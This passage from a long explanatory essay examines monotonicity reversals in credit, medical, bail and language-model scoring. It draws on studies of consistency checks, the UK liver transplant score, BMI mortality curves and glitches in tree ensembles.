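| Boston house prices, crime rate | 14.37 | 14.02 | 11.66 | 11.07 |
| Fuel economy, weight | 9.33 | 9.19 | 9.04 | 8.92 |

The figures are mean squared errors, and they fall in both rows. However, their standard deviations over three data splits are about 2 to 3.5, so the gain for fuel economy could easily be chance. Accuracy hardly changed in the two classification datasets. The results are better evidence that correction does little harm than that it helps.

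### What the accuracy cost shows about a reversal

As with the credit-card data, a lender can judge a reversal by comparing how well models with and without the constraint predict outcomes for new customers. If the constrained model predicts just as well, the data provided little evidence for the reversal, and the lender has little reason not to use that model. If it predicts much worse, the reversal probably reflects a pattern that recurs, and someone should review the features and the expectation that the reversal contradicts.

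In Koklev's benchmark, monotonicity constraints typically reduced AUC by less than 0.2% on the two largest datasets, which had about 150,000 and 1,000,000 borrowers. If the constraints had been suppressing real patterns, more data should have made those patterns clearer and the loss harder to avoid. The small loss therefore suggests that most of the chosen directions were right, or at least harmless, for those borrowers. On the small German dataset, one software library produced better models with the constraints, as we would expect if the constraints mainly removed noise.

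The earthquake models, by contrast, lost 10 to 13 points of test accuracy under monotonicity constraints. Kumar attributes their reversals to sparse data, but few test sites should lie in sparse regions, so removing noise there shouldn't reduce accuracy that much. The loss also appeared in tenfold cross-validation, where the boosted trees scored 83.2% without constraints and 67.4% with them. The constraint on shaking seems to be the main problem, since it alone accounts for 9.6 of the 12.9 points that the additive model lost.

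I suspect that the models were using shaking as a clue to location. The same earthquake shook all the sites, so shaking probably varied gradually across the city, and a particular value might identify a neighbourhood with unusually weak or firm soil, since soil type isn't one of the four features. Such a pattern would help to predict other sites in Christchurch but could fail completely in the next earthquake. Kumar could test this by adding soil data, or by holding out whole neighbourhoods instead of individual sites. If the constraint then reduced accuracy by less, the expectation about shaking would look right.

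Tan's second paper uses records of 458,913 American Express customers to measure how much accuracy a model loses under stricter rules. Its accuracy measure averages a ranking score with the share of defaulters found among the riskiest 4% of customers. An unconstrained model with 188 columns scored 0.783. Keeping only the 87 columns to which Tan could assign a direction, and constraining them all, lowered the score by about 0.014. Replacing the columns with 15 constrained summaries lowered the score by about 0.090. Both changes also discard information, so monotonicity accounts for only part of each drop.

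The unconstrained model moved against the assigned direction in 9.1% to 15.2% of tests that raised the value in one column, while the constrained models never did. However, Tan took the directions from the development data, not from lenders. A small loss in performance is less surprising when the directions come from the data, so this experiment provides less evidence than Koklev's about whether experts' expectations are correct.

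Tan also found a case where the rule that owing more must never improve a score might need review. A customer whose balance swings widely from month to month may be riskier than one with a steady balance. But raising the balance in the lowest month makes the history steadier, so a score that penalises swings can improve when the customer owes more. Letting the summaries use volatility with no fixed direction improved accuracy by about 0.01, but Tan excludes volatility from the strictest models to keep the rule. The second paper describes the rule as a requirement of regulated credit scoring and cites the 2011 guidance that US regulators replaced in April. The first paper more accurately calls it a commitment the author chose.

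That first paper argues that comparing constrained with unconstrained models can mislead. Many lenders already feed simple totals and maximums into constrained trees, so their current model is monotone and they need to know whether another monotone model would predict better. This is a good argument for choosing a model, but diagnosing a reversal requires an unconstrained model for comparison, and both models should use the same columns and test customers. In Tan's simulated data, the constraint lowered AUC by less than 0.0017, but monotone rules generated those data, so a small loss was almost guaranteed.

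The accuracy lost by constraining a model doesn't prove whether a reversal is real. Biased labels can cause a large loss even when the expectation is right, as in the résumé example, and a real reversal may cause only a small overall loss if it affects very few people. Suppose a constrained and an unconstrained model disagree about 100 of 20,000 test customers, and the unconstrained one is right about 60 of them and the other about 40. The unconstrained model's overall accuracy is only 0.1 percentage points higher, but its accuracy among those 100 customers is 20 points higher. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still arise by chance about 6% of the time, so the lender would need more customers like these before deciding which model to trust.

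## Wrong-direction tests of language models

A lender could also paste an application into a language model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models, and ask for a score out of 100. A solver can't handle models of this size, so the tester has to compare pairs of applications.

### Writing the two versions

A tester can check an ordinary credit model by changing one number in one field, but a language model reads a whole document, and any word may affect the answer. Giving a job applicant five more years of experience, for example, means changing dates and probably adding an employer, which also makes the résumé longer. If the score falls, the tester can't be sure the added experience caused it. There is also no fixed list of features to test, because the next applicant may mention something nobody thought of.

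Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built résumés from lists of qualifications. They split job advertisements into required and preferred qualifications, and had a language model write a résumé that met exactly the required ones. They then removed some of these to make a weaker candidate, or added preferred ones to make a stronger candidate. The stronger candidate in each pair has every relevant qualification that the weaker one has and at least one more, so this is a test of group monotonicity. They read 80 pairs themselves and removed four with minor errors, such as a skill that changed only in the summary.

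How the tester asks for a judgement also affects the result. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tried six answer formats on 210 résumés with four models, after fifteen experts had reviewed the intended order of the candidates. When a model compared two résumés side by side, its choice depended on which came first. Numerical scores generally distinguished changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) avoids the order problem by having the model score each résumé separately and then comparing the scores.

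Language models also generate text partly at random, so the same application might score 64 in one run and 61 in the next. A setting called *temperature* controls the randomness, but answers can vary even at a temperature of zero. The tester therefore has to run each version several times and compare averages or medians.

### Why at least one answer is wrong

Fluri and colleagues wanted to test models on questions whose answers nobody can check. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. It should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, which a team must do to win. If it gives 40% for the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong, and the tester knows this before the tournament starts.

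A *consistency check* needs a relation between inputs that guarantees a relation between the true answers. If the model's answers violate that relation, at least one is wrong, but the check doesn't show which. All of them may be wrong, as they would be if Argentina's real chances were 20% and 90%.

The bail test is different because its expected direction is a norm. Fluri and colleagues asked whether a suspect should get bail rather than whether the suspect would reoffend. They reasoned that, beyond some number of crimes, one more might conceivably be associated with a lower chance of reoffending, but that granting bail because of the additional crime would clearly be unfair. A violating pair therefore shows that at least one decision is unfair by that standard, not necessarily that a prediction is false.

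### Forecasts and bail decisions in 2023

For the forecasting test, Fluri and colleagues wrote 50 questions about quantities that can move only one way, such as the men's 100-metre record or the number of people who have climbed Everest. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for a figure for each of five years from 2025 to 2040, and took the median of three runs at temperature 0 or six runs at temperature 0.5. A violation was strong if the rank measure exceeded 0.2. (Ties alone can't push the measure that high.)

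| Model | Strong violations, temperature 0 | Strong violations, temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 42.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4 | 16.0% | 12.0% |

At temperature 0, the newer model had strong violations on 8 questions and the older one on 21, a gap too large to put down to chance. At temperature 0.5, the counts were 6 and 13, which is a less convincing difference. Both models are long out of date, so the figures are mainly useful as a baseline.

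The bail test used the records of 1,560 real suspects. For each suspect, the researchers wrote five slightly worse records and five slightly better ones by changing the charge or the number of earlier offences. In 78 cases (5%), they report, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail on the original record but changed its answer when the record got worse. Only three were outright switches from no to yes, and most of the others involved an undecided answer. (Their breakdown also lists seven switches from yes to no, which would be violations only if the record had improved, so the 78 probably include both kinds of change.)

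The model could err in any of ten comparisons for each suspect, so the 78 cases could come from as few as 78 of 15,600 comparisons, or 0.5%.

### How much is randomness?

Fluri and colleagues estimated the effect of randomness in a related test, which checked whether GPT-3.5-turbo gave the same probability to four wordings of one question. When they repeated the test with the same wording all four times, the answers differed by more than 0.2 on 6% of the questions, compared with about 30% when the wording varied. Randomness therefore explained less than a fifth of these strong violations.

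That result doesn't carry over directly to forecasts for successive years. For some of those questions, GPT-4's six answers varied enough that a curve moving only in the right direction could fit within their spread, but for at least one question no such curve existed. The bail test would need its own control, such as sending the original record ten more times and counting how often the decision changed.

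Newer evidence suggests that randomness can cause a large share of monotonicity violations. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) studied a forecaster that combines GPT-5.1 with news searches. Averaging ten runs per question reduced the size of its violations by 53%, so about half of their size was probably due to variation between runs. A random reversal may harm an applicant as much as a systematic one. A lender can reduce random reversals by averaging more runs, but this won't correct a model that consistently gives the lower income a better score.

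Violation rates also depend on whether the model sees both questions at once. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested three models on three rules of probability, including the rule that an event can't be more probable than another event it implies. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke this rule when it gave a 60% probability to holding 70% of the Donbass and an 80% probability to holding 75% of it. When the researchers asked each question in a separate chat, violation rates were above 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in one conversation, the rate across all three rules fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4, a smaller Google model.

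There were only ten scenarios per rule, but the difference is large. It may also explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on chains such as bitcoin above $200,000 and bitcoin above $220,000. Those thresholds belong to a single forecasting event, so the models probably saw them together. A lender scores each applicant separately, so separate chats are the more realistic test for lending.

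### Loans, job applicants and patients

*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) had 18 models rate fictional applicants for a loan, a job interview and a flat. The study is mainly about race and gender, but it also varied whether the applicant had a degree. The loan applicants all had an income of $50,000, a credit score of 680 and the same debts and savings. Each model rated each profile ten times on a scale from 0 to 100.

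| Setting | Average effect of a degree | Models that rated degree holders higher | Of these, statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | +1.54 points | 16 of 18 | 10 |
| Job interview | +2.13 points | 18 of 18 | 16 |
| Flat | +1.22 points | 12 of 18 | 8 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite rated prospective tenants lower if they had a degree. This is a reversal only if the landlord wants a degree to count in a tenant's favour. An employer may well want a degree to help an applicant, but a landlord who already knows a tenant's income, credit score and references may have no view about degrees.

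These effects are also averages over 16 combinations of age, race, gender and citizenship, so they can hide reversals for particular applicants, just as a partial dependence plot can. And because Chupilkin held finances constant, the experiment doesn't test whether a higher income or a better credit score ever lowers a rating. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) comes closer to testing this for mortgages. It plots a language model's approval rate against credit score, and the rate should rise with the score, but these rates are averages too. A test for the woman who corrected her income would have to change only the income in a single application.

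An older experiment did change one number in each application. Yang (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models*, told GPT-3.5 how real borrowers had repaid and asked what would have happened at a different interest rate. A higher rate shouldn't turn a default into full repayment, and 85.3% of the answers met this condition. Nearly all (99.6%) met the other condition, that a lower rate shouldn't turn a repaid loan into a default.

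The evidence on job applicants is more direct. Castleman and colleagues gave nine models pairs of résumés and let them choose one candidate or abstain. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better-qualified candidate in 96% of pairs, while many of the models scored below 95%. Larger and newer models generally did better, and all of them did worse when the two résumés were more alike. The failures include abstentions as well as wrong choices, so the share of true reversals is lower than the failure rate, and the researchers count the two separately.

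A test that rewords a résumé without changing the candidate's qualifications measures whether the model's decision is stable. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations* points out that when rewording changes which of two candidates wins, the change may introduce an error or correct one. By contrast, a lower score for the stronger candidate shows that the order is wrong.

The closest test on patient data used three conventional models, not language models. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) tested models of heart disease against five rules about which way their predictions should move. It found violation rates of 27% to 87%, even though the models' AUCs were between 0.849 and 0.900. The researchers also deliberately flipped the sign of a blood pressure feature. AUC didn't reveal the fault, but the violation rate shifted by 31 to 67 percentage points. The same kind of test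 should work on a language model that reads patients' notes, if someone writes the test pairs carefully.

### Evaluators of cited answers

Many AI systems attach sources to their answers, and developers use other language models to judge whether each source supports the claim. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests these evaluators by keeping the source the same and strengthening the claim. If a study reports that a drug is associated with an adverse event, the claim that the drug "is associated with" the event should get a higher support score than the claim that it "causes" the event. Other pairs of claims change "may" to "will", or a range to an exact number.

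The *monotonicity violation rate* is the share of pairs in which the stronger claim scores at least as high as the one the source supports. It therefore counts ties as violations, as well as pairs for which the evaluator gives no usable answer. The researchers tested four models on 198 pairs, which makes 792 judgements per set of instructions:

| Instructions to the evaluator | Violation rate | Average score gap |
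|---|---|---|
| Judge whether the source supports the claim | 47.2% | 0.333 |
| Judge whether the claim is stronger than the source allows | 24.5% | 0.753 |
| The same, with a list of five ways to overstate | 24.5% | 0.754 |
| Judge by irrelevant criteria | 50.9% | 0.480 |

The irrelevant criteria were a control to show that the improvement didn't come merely from longer or more detailed instructions. Naming the five kinds of overstatement didn't help either, so the improvement came from telling the evaluator to consider the strength of the claim.

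Very few of the remaining violations can be true reversals. With the list of five ways to overstate, each claim scored either 1 or 0, so the gap is 1 for a pair in the right order, 0 for a tie and −1 for a reversal. The evaluators put 598 of the 792 pairs in the right order, so the average gap would be 598/792, or 0.755, if there were no reversals. The reported average of 0.754 allows for about one reversal, so the other 193 or so violations must be ties or unusable answers.

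Counting ties as failures makes sense here, because an evaluator that approves both "may help" and "will help" doesn't catch the exaggeration. But the definition that applies to credit scores allows a score to stay the same, and by that definition these evaluators were almost perfectly monotone.

### Confidence in an easier question

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to a model's confidence in its own answers. They use two-step questions, such as "Where was the director of this film born?" The easier version names the director and asks only where that person was born. Their rule, *entailment monotonicity*, requires the model to be at least as confident about the easier question as about the two-step one.

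The test used two main measures of confidence. The first was the share of 16 runs of a question that gave the most common answer. By this measure, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen had higher confidence on the harder of the two questions 31.0% of the time. The second was the model's stated confidence when prompted, which was higher on the harder question only 4.9% of the time. The lower figure isn't reassuring, because stated confidence was close to the maximum for almost every question and so had little room to differ between the two.

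Matta and colleagues note that a violation measured by repeated runs may mean that the model's beliefs are incoherent, or that the variation between runs is a poor guide to what it believes. Sampling noise also adds to the number of measured violations. If the model's most common answer has a true frequency of 80% on both questions, its measured frequency will be higher on the harder question in about 40% of tests with 16 runs per question.

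I think the rule can also flag confidence levels that don't contradict each other. Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to the director being a famous Frenchman, and so to the answer being France. The easier question names the real director, about whom the model has little information, and its confidence drops to 30%. The first answer is wrong, but the two confidence levels are consistent, because the easier question supplies new information. Restricting the test to cases where the model already identifies the right director would remove this problem and show how much of the 31.0% remains.

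### Does consistency track accuracy?

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. They applied ten consistency checks to a range of models and compared each model's violations with its *Brier score*, the average squared difference between its forecasts and the outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. The check closest to monotonicity requires a model to give an event at least as high a probability as any event that implies it.

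| Measure | Correlation with Brier score, prediction-market questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations when one event implies another | 0.51 to 0.52 | 0.21 to 0.30 |
| Violations of the rule for conditional probability | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| Error rate on a college-level knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The ranges come from two ways of measuring the violations. Models that broke the monotone rule less tended to forecast better, but an ordinary knowledge test predicted forecasting skill slightly better. Conditional probabilities were much more informative, perhaps because they are harder to get right with a simple strategy, whereas a forecaster that answers 50% to every question never breaks the monotone rule. The sample of models was small, and part of the correlation exists because better models do better at most things.

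Making a forecaster more consistent is a stronger test of the connection between consistency and accuracy. Paleka and colleagues adjusted the forecasts of the small model GPT-4o-mini so that they broke fewer rules. The forecasts became more consistent on the targeted rules, which didn't include the monotone rule, but they didn't reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy.

A little arithmetic shows why repairing a violating pair usually brings only a small gain. Take Gemini's forecasts of 0.6 for holding 70% of the Donbass and 0.8 for holding 75%. The closest consistent pair is 0.7 and 0.7, which is also what isotonic regression gives. These are the total squared errors for each possible outcome:

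| Outcome | Original forecasts | Repaired forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 70% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| At least 70% but less than 75% | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| At least 75% | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The repaired pair has a lower combined error than the original forecasts in all three possible cases, but in two of them the difference is only 0.02. The repair can also make a single forecast worse. If the outcome is at least 75%, the error on the second question rises from 0.04 to 0.09.

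Yuan and colleagues compared several repairs on 1,587 questions. For each question, they generated related ones, including a chain in which each event implies the next, and ran the GPT-5.1 forecaster on all of them. They then trained a smaller model to produce new probabilities from the forecasts and the reasoning behind them.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in monotonicity violations |
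|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −82.5% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −53.5% |
| Closest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained language model asked to reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every violation gained little accuracy or lost some. The trained model was the most accurate, though it left about a sixth of the violations in place. Its training rewarded accuracy on past events as well as consistency, so the improvement doesn't show that consistency itself made the forecasts better. When the researchers withheld the forecaster's reasoning, the gain in Brier score shrank to 2.7%, about the same as the gain from replacing the forecasts with the closest consistent ones. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from rechecking the evidence for each forecast when forecasts conflict.

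## What a reversal shows about reliability, and what it does not

Repairing a language model's violating pairs makes its forecasts only slightly more accurate, so a model with reversals isn't necessarily a poor predictor. The meaning of a reversal depends on whether people expected the opposite direction because of a fact, a norm or a habit.

### When the direction is a fact

Suppose that when two applicants differ only in income, the higher earner is always at least as likely to repay. A model gives the lower earner a 55% chance of repaying and the higher earner a 45% chance. If f₁ and f₂ are these two scores and p₁ ≤ p₂ are the true chances, then

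|f₁ − p₁| + |f₂ − p₂| ≥ (f₁ − p₁) + (p₂ − f₂) ≥ f₁ − f₂ = 0.10.

The two errors add up to at least 10 percentage points, so at least one score is off by 5 or more, but the lender can't tell which. If the scores are points, such as 640 and 625, the reversal shows only that their order is wrong.

This reasoning works only if the fact holds for people as the records describe them. It doesn't hold in the example of the university that gives everyone a 2.7, so both of the model's predictions can be right on average despite the reversal.

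The UK's liver transplant scheme contained a reversal on a matter of fact, the effect of cancer on survival. Since March 2018, the scheme has offered many donated livers to the patient with the highest Transplant Benefit Score, which is the patient's predicted survival over five years with a transplant minus their predicted survival without one. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) reported in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* that the score could predict longer survival for a patient with cancer than for the same patient without it. Longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers the score and moves the patient down the queue.

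Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, give the formula. It predicts survival without a transplant by adding up, over a series of times t, the patient's chance of still being alive:

S₀(t)^exp(β · (x − μ)).

S₀(t) is the survival curve of a typical patient, and the exponent adjusts it for the patient's own features x. The scheme uses one S₀, β and μ for patients with cancer and another set for patients without it. Suppose that 80% of typical patients without cancer survive a year, that 90% of typical patients with cancer do, and that the exponent is 1.5 under both models. The predicted chance of surviving the year is then 0.8^1.5, or 72%, without cancer and 0.9^1.5, or 85%, with it. Switching between the models would produce a reversal even if both had sensible weights. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*,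 Narayanan, Wang and colleagues say this may be why the problem went unnoticed for so long, since it isn't obvious from the weights and shows up only when somebody simulates patients.

A reader's comment under that article cites a published reply that defends the score, partly on the grounds that young patients with cancer have more stable livers. In NHS Blood and Transplant's November 2021 paper *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the model's reference patient with cancer had a bilirubin level of 22, compared with 62 for the one without. High bilirubin is a sign of a failing liver, so these figures fit the reply's claim. More stable livers could explain why patients with cancer lived longer on the waiting list. But developing a tumour doesn't make anyone's liver more stable, so this explanation doesn't justify predicting that a particular patient would live longer with cancer.

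### When the direction is a norm or a habit

If the direction is a norm, the model can break it even when both scores are accurate. Suppose people earning $3,200 a month defaulted slightly more often than people earning $3,000. The lender would still have marked the woman down for earning more, and better data would not excuse that. Nor would the reversal be evidence that the lender's predictions were poor. Tan takes this view of credit scores that fall when a customer's exposure rises, treating a model that breaks the rule as inadmissible however accurate it is.

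If the direction is only a habit, the expectation may be the mistake. Suppose a lender is 80% sure of a direction. It thinks a model would show a reversal 30% of the time if the direction were right, because of noise, and 90% of the time if it were wrong. After seeing a reversal, the lender should be

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 57%

sure of the direction. If it had been 99% sure at the start, it should still be 97% sure. These inputs are invented, but they show why the same reversal should count against the model in one case and leave the question open in another.

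Body mass index (BMI), weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, is a good example of a feature whose relationship with risk really changes direction. Kimura, Inoue and Yasunaga (2026), in *Body Roundness Index and Body Shape Index as Predictors for All‐Cause Mortality*, followed 778,812 people in Japan, of whom 14,690 died. The risk of death was lowest at a BMI of about 23.6 and higher on both sides, whereas someone building a life insurance model might assume that it rises with BMI. They also studied body roundness, a measure based on waist and height. The table gives death rates relative to the middle of five bands, and the adjusted figures allow for age, sex, lifestyle and existing illness.

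| Band | BMI, adjusted | Body roundness, unadjusted | Body roundness, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.83 | 0.94 | 1.34 |
| Second | 1.21 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| Middle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fourth | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| Highest | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.37 |

A monotonicity constraint on BMI would make the model miss the very high risk of underweight people. If we give the five bands equal weight and fit the closest curve that never falls, the result is flat at 1.26, so BMI would have no effect on predicted risk. Weighting the bands by population would change the numbers, but no curve that never falls can give underweight people a higher risk than everyone else.

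A tester can also get the expected direction wrong by taking it from raw averages. In the raw averages for body roundness, risk never falls as roundness rises, but with the other features held fixed, it falls and then rises. The tester would therefore report a reversal in a model that had learned the adjusted relation correctly.

Illness can also cause weight loss, which makes low weight look more dangerous than it is. Kimura and colleagues tried to limit this by excluding people with less than two years of follow-up, although slower illnesses could still distort the curve. The curve is useful for predicting deaths, but it doesn't show that a thin person would live longer by gaining weight.

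The turning point also varies by population. *Body mass index and mortality in a nationally representative cohort* (Cois, 2025) reports the lowest mortality at a BMI of 30 to 35 among 10,917 South African adults. A tester could require risk to fall up to some BMI and rise after it, but would need to estimate the turning point for the population the model will score.

### Are glitches a better alarm?

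*Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* objects to using monotonicity as a general test because many reversals match the training data. The researchers regard these as anticipated behaviour, so a tester who reported every reversal would raise many false alarms. The violation rates mentioned earlier, from random points in ten tree models, break down as follows:

| Dataset | Model trained to resist small input changes | Ordinary model |
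|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.04% | 15.77% |
| Diabetes | 22.41% | 35.45% |
| ijcnn1, a public benchmark | 9.39% | 9.79% |
| Web spam | 14.94% | 6.39% |
| "Binary" | 1.16% | 0.61% |

These rates are high, but we can't tell from them how many of the alarms were false. The researchers inspected violations by hand and report that "many" matched the training data, without giving a count. They also don't say whether they expected the output of these models to rise or fall with each feature. In a web spam model, for example, there may be no reason to expect the output to rise with a given feature, so a fall wouldn't be the kind of reversal that matters to a lender.

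Matching the training data doesn't show that a model is acceptable either, because a model can match résumé ratings by copying their age discrimination. The objection is strongest when the expected direction comes from habit and the data are good, as with BMI, and weak when the expected direction is a norm.

As an alternative, the researchers propose looking for *glitches*, where the output abruptly falls and rises, or rises and falls, as one feature increases over a small range. Take three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ only in that feature, with x in the middle. If the output at x is lower than at both ends, or higher than at both, the glitch has magnitude

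min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / (x⁺ − x⁻).

Curve A from the comparison of measures has scores of 0.55, 0.45 and 0.60 at incomes of $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000. The smaller of the two jumps is 0.10 and the income range is $20,000, so the magnitude is 0.005 per thousand dollars. The same dip within a range of $200 would have a magnitude of 0.5.

Limiting how steeply a model's score can change also limits the size of its glitches. If the score can change by at most L per unit of the feature, no glitch can exceed L/2, because the score has to go one way and come back within the same range.

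The main example is a model that predicts whether a breast lump is malignant. One of its features is the average number of concave points on the outlines of the cells, and more of them usually make cancer more likely. With every other feature fixed, the model gave these outputs:

| Mean concave points | Predicted likelihood of malignancy |
|---|---|
| 0.05069 | 0.80 |
| 0.05259 | 0.29 |
| 0.05390 | 0.71 |

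Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model would classify the first lump as malignant, the second as benign and the third as malignant.

The researchers prove that deciding whether a set of decision trees has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even if each tree is only four levels deep. A proposed glitch is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every such model.

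The argument turns a logic puzzle into a model, as Wurm's proof for neural networks does. Each of the puzzle's m conditions gets two trees, which share a part that outputs 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false. A control feature switches on the first tree of every pair at low values, the second at high values, and neither in between. If some assignment satisfies all the conditions, the total for that assignment goes from m to 0 and back to m as the control feature increases. Otherwise the total can't exceed m − 1 at low or high values. Finding a large enough glitch therefore solves the puzzle.

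Real models are easier to check. The researchers' tool found glitches in almost all of the 15 models they tried, which had up to 1,000 trees. The search for the largest glitch hit its 5,000-second time limit on five of them, so those models may have larger glitches than the tool found.

Glitches were also much rarer than instability, another kind of alarm, in which a small change to an input flips the decision. Near the test cases of the ten models in the table, the researchers found 177 glitches and 5,440 cases of instability. About 80% of the instability cases matched the training data. The researchers don't report how many of the 177 glitches did, but one of their illustrations is a glitch that matched the data, so the lower count doesn't show that glitches are a more accurate alarm.

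For credit scoring, the larger problem is that some drops in score don't count as glitches. Curve B stays flat and then drops by 0.08 without recovering, so it has no glitch. The applicant whose score falls steadily from 0.70 to 0.38 as income rises from $20,000 to $60,000 has none either. A slow dip that recovers is a glitch, but its magnitude is low because it covers a wide range. The search also reports only glitches that flip the decision, so with a cut-off of 0.5 it would miss a swing from 0.95 to 0.55 and back.

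Searching for glitches seems most useful for features without an agreed direction, such as age, because a sudden swing in the score between neighbouring values is suspicious whichever way the score should move. When a norm sets the direction, the lender needs to find every reversal, including slow ones that a search for glitches can miss.

### Could anyone have these inputs?

The breast cancer example uses a record that no patient could have, and the oncologists' confirmation doesn't resolve this problem. The standard error of the cell radius is fixed at −0.6, although a standard error can't be negative. The "worst" cell area, which is an average over the largest cells, is also smaller than the average area over all the cells.

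The glitch may still affect real patients. A decision tree only checks which side of each threshold a value falls on, so the model treats −0.6 like any other value below its lowest threshold for that feature. A patient with a small positive standard error might get the same three outputs. Replacing the impossible values with the nearest possible ones and rerunning the model would test this.

Other inputs are impossible because they change a feature that can't change alone. When a liver patient develops cancer, their recorded main disease changes, and so do the number and size of their tumours. Their lab results may change too, or they may go into hospital. Cheon and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients without cancer, then added cancer to each one's record under three assumptions. One changed only the cancer features, another also let lab values such as sodium vary at random, and the third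 made hospital stays and kidney trouble more likely.

The results depended heavily on the assumption. Among patients aged 40 to 59, predicted survival broke the expected order for about 10% when lab values varied, but for more than 50% under each of the other two assumptions. After correcting for the three tests, Cheon and colleagues flagged a violation under at least one assumption in 12% of this age group, compared with 99.9% of patients under 39 and 74% of those over 60.

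These percentages are rough. The paper describes testing 30 variations per patient with a threshold of 0.01, but its formula requires about 300 variations, ln(0.05)/ln(0.99), to reach a conclusion at that threshold. The very high rate among younger patients is still hard to dismiss, and a developer could find the same fault by adding cancer to a few dozen simulated records.

### One extreme reversal or many small ones

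The size of the largest reversal doesn't determine how much harm a model does. Suppose one model lowers a single applicant's score by 0.40 for having a higher income, and another lowers 2,000 applicants' scores by 0.02 each. If the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, reversals would cause an average of 0.4 refusals under the first model and 40 under the second.

The single large reversal may still be more informative about the model's reliability. A drop of 0.02 could come from slight noise, but a drop of 0.40 means the model behaves very strangely somewhere, and the tester doesn't yet know how many similar places the test has missed. For this reason, a reversal far from the cut-off is also worth investigating, even if it changes no decision today.

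A queue may have no fixed cut-off. A small reversal can determine which of two patients with similar scores gets a liver, while a large one may make no difference to somebody far down the list.

### What a monotone model can still get wrong

A model that gives everyone a score of 600 is monotone in every feature, but it can't distinguish low-risk applicants from high-risk ones. A more realistic fault is poor calibration. Suppose a model outputs the square of each applicant's true probability of default, so that a true risk of 20% becomes 4% and a true risk of 50% becomes 25%. It ranks applicants perfectly and never reverses. But a lender that makes 100 loans at a predicted risk of 4% should expect about 20 defaults instead of four.

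A monotone model can also discriminate. If it takes 40 points off everyone from one neighbourhood, their scores can still rise with income. As the results on group averages showed, even a model that favours a group at every combination of the other features can give that group a lower average score.

A model that passes a test for reversals may still not respond to a feature when it should. Cheon and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania risk score that predicted that every male defendant under 21 would reoffend, whatever his criminal history. They then trained models on records of 29,400 people from New York and tested whether a person's prediction would change if their criminal record were cleared and they took part in more programmes. For 17.3% of those predicted to reoffend, the prediction was effectively fixed. A test for reversals would pass all of these predictions, because a prediction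 that never changes can't move the wrong way.

In Tan's simulations, the scores of monotone tree models stopped changing once exposures rose above the range of the training data. A lender using such a model in a severe downturn might therefore be unable to tell its most indebted customers apart.

Finally, the model may predict the wrong thing. Narayanan and colleagues explain that the liver score counts survival for only five years. Younger patients are more likely than older ones to survive five years without a transplant and about as likely to survive five years with one, so their calculated benefit is smaller. Both predictions move with age in a plausible way. But a young patient could gain decades of life, and the score doesn't count anything after the fifth year. Patient representatives had warned about this in 2015.

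### What a constraint can hide

An unexpected result can be the first sign of a problem in the data. When statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant tried to update the liver score, they got "some unexpected results" and investigated. They found few deaths on the waiting list recorded more than two years after registration, because most patients had received a transplant, died or left the list by then. This made predictions of longer survival unreliable. In their simulations with real survival data, the share of livers for which a cancer patient ranked first ranged from 2% to 24%, depending on which years' data they used and which year of registration they used as the baseline. A constraint that forced predicted survival down for cancer patients would have removed the reversal without revealing these problems.

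A lender could hide a coding error in the same way. Suppose it records missing incomes as zero, and 1,000 customers with missing incomes repaid 95% of the time. Another 1,000 customers actually had very low incomes and repaid 75% of the time. In an unconstrained model, predicted repayment would fall steeply just above zero, which should prompt somebody to check the zeros. A constrained model would predict 85% repayment for both groups. The curve would look sensible, but the lender would underestimate the risk of its poorest customers by 10 percentage points.

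Constraints can also fail because training can use correlated features to get around them, as the developers of InterpretML, a library for readable models, warn in Garve's discussion thread *Monotone models*. Suppose a loan model includes both monthly and annual income, and the lender constrains only the monthly figure. When the woman's monthly income rises by $200, her annual income rises too. The monthly curve might add 5 points while the annual curve subtracts 20, so her score falls by 15. A test that changes only her monthly income would miss this drop because it holds the annual figure fixed.

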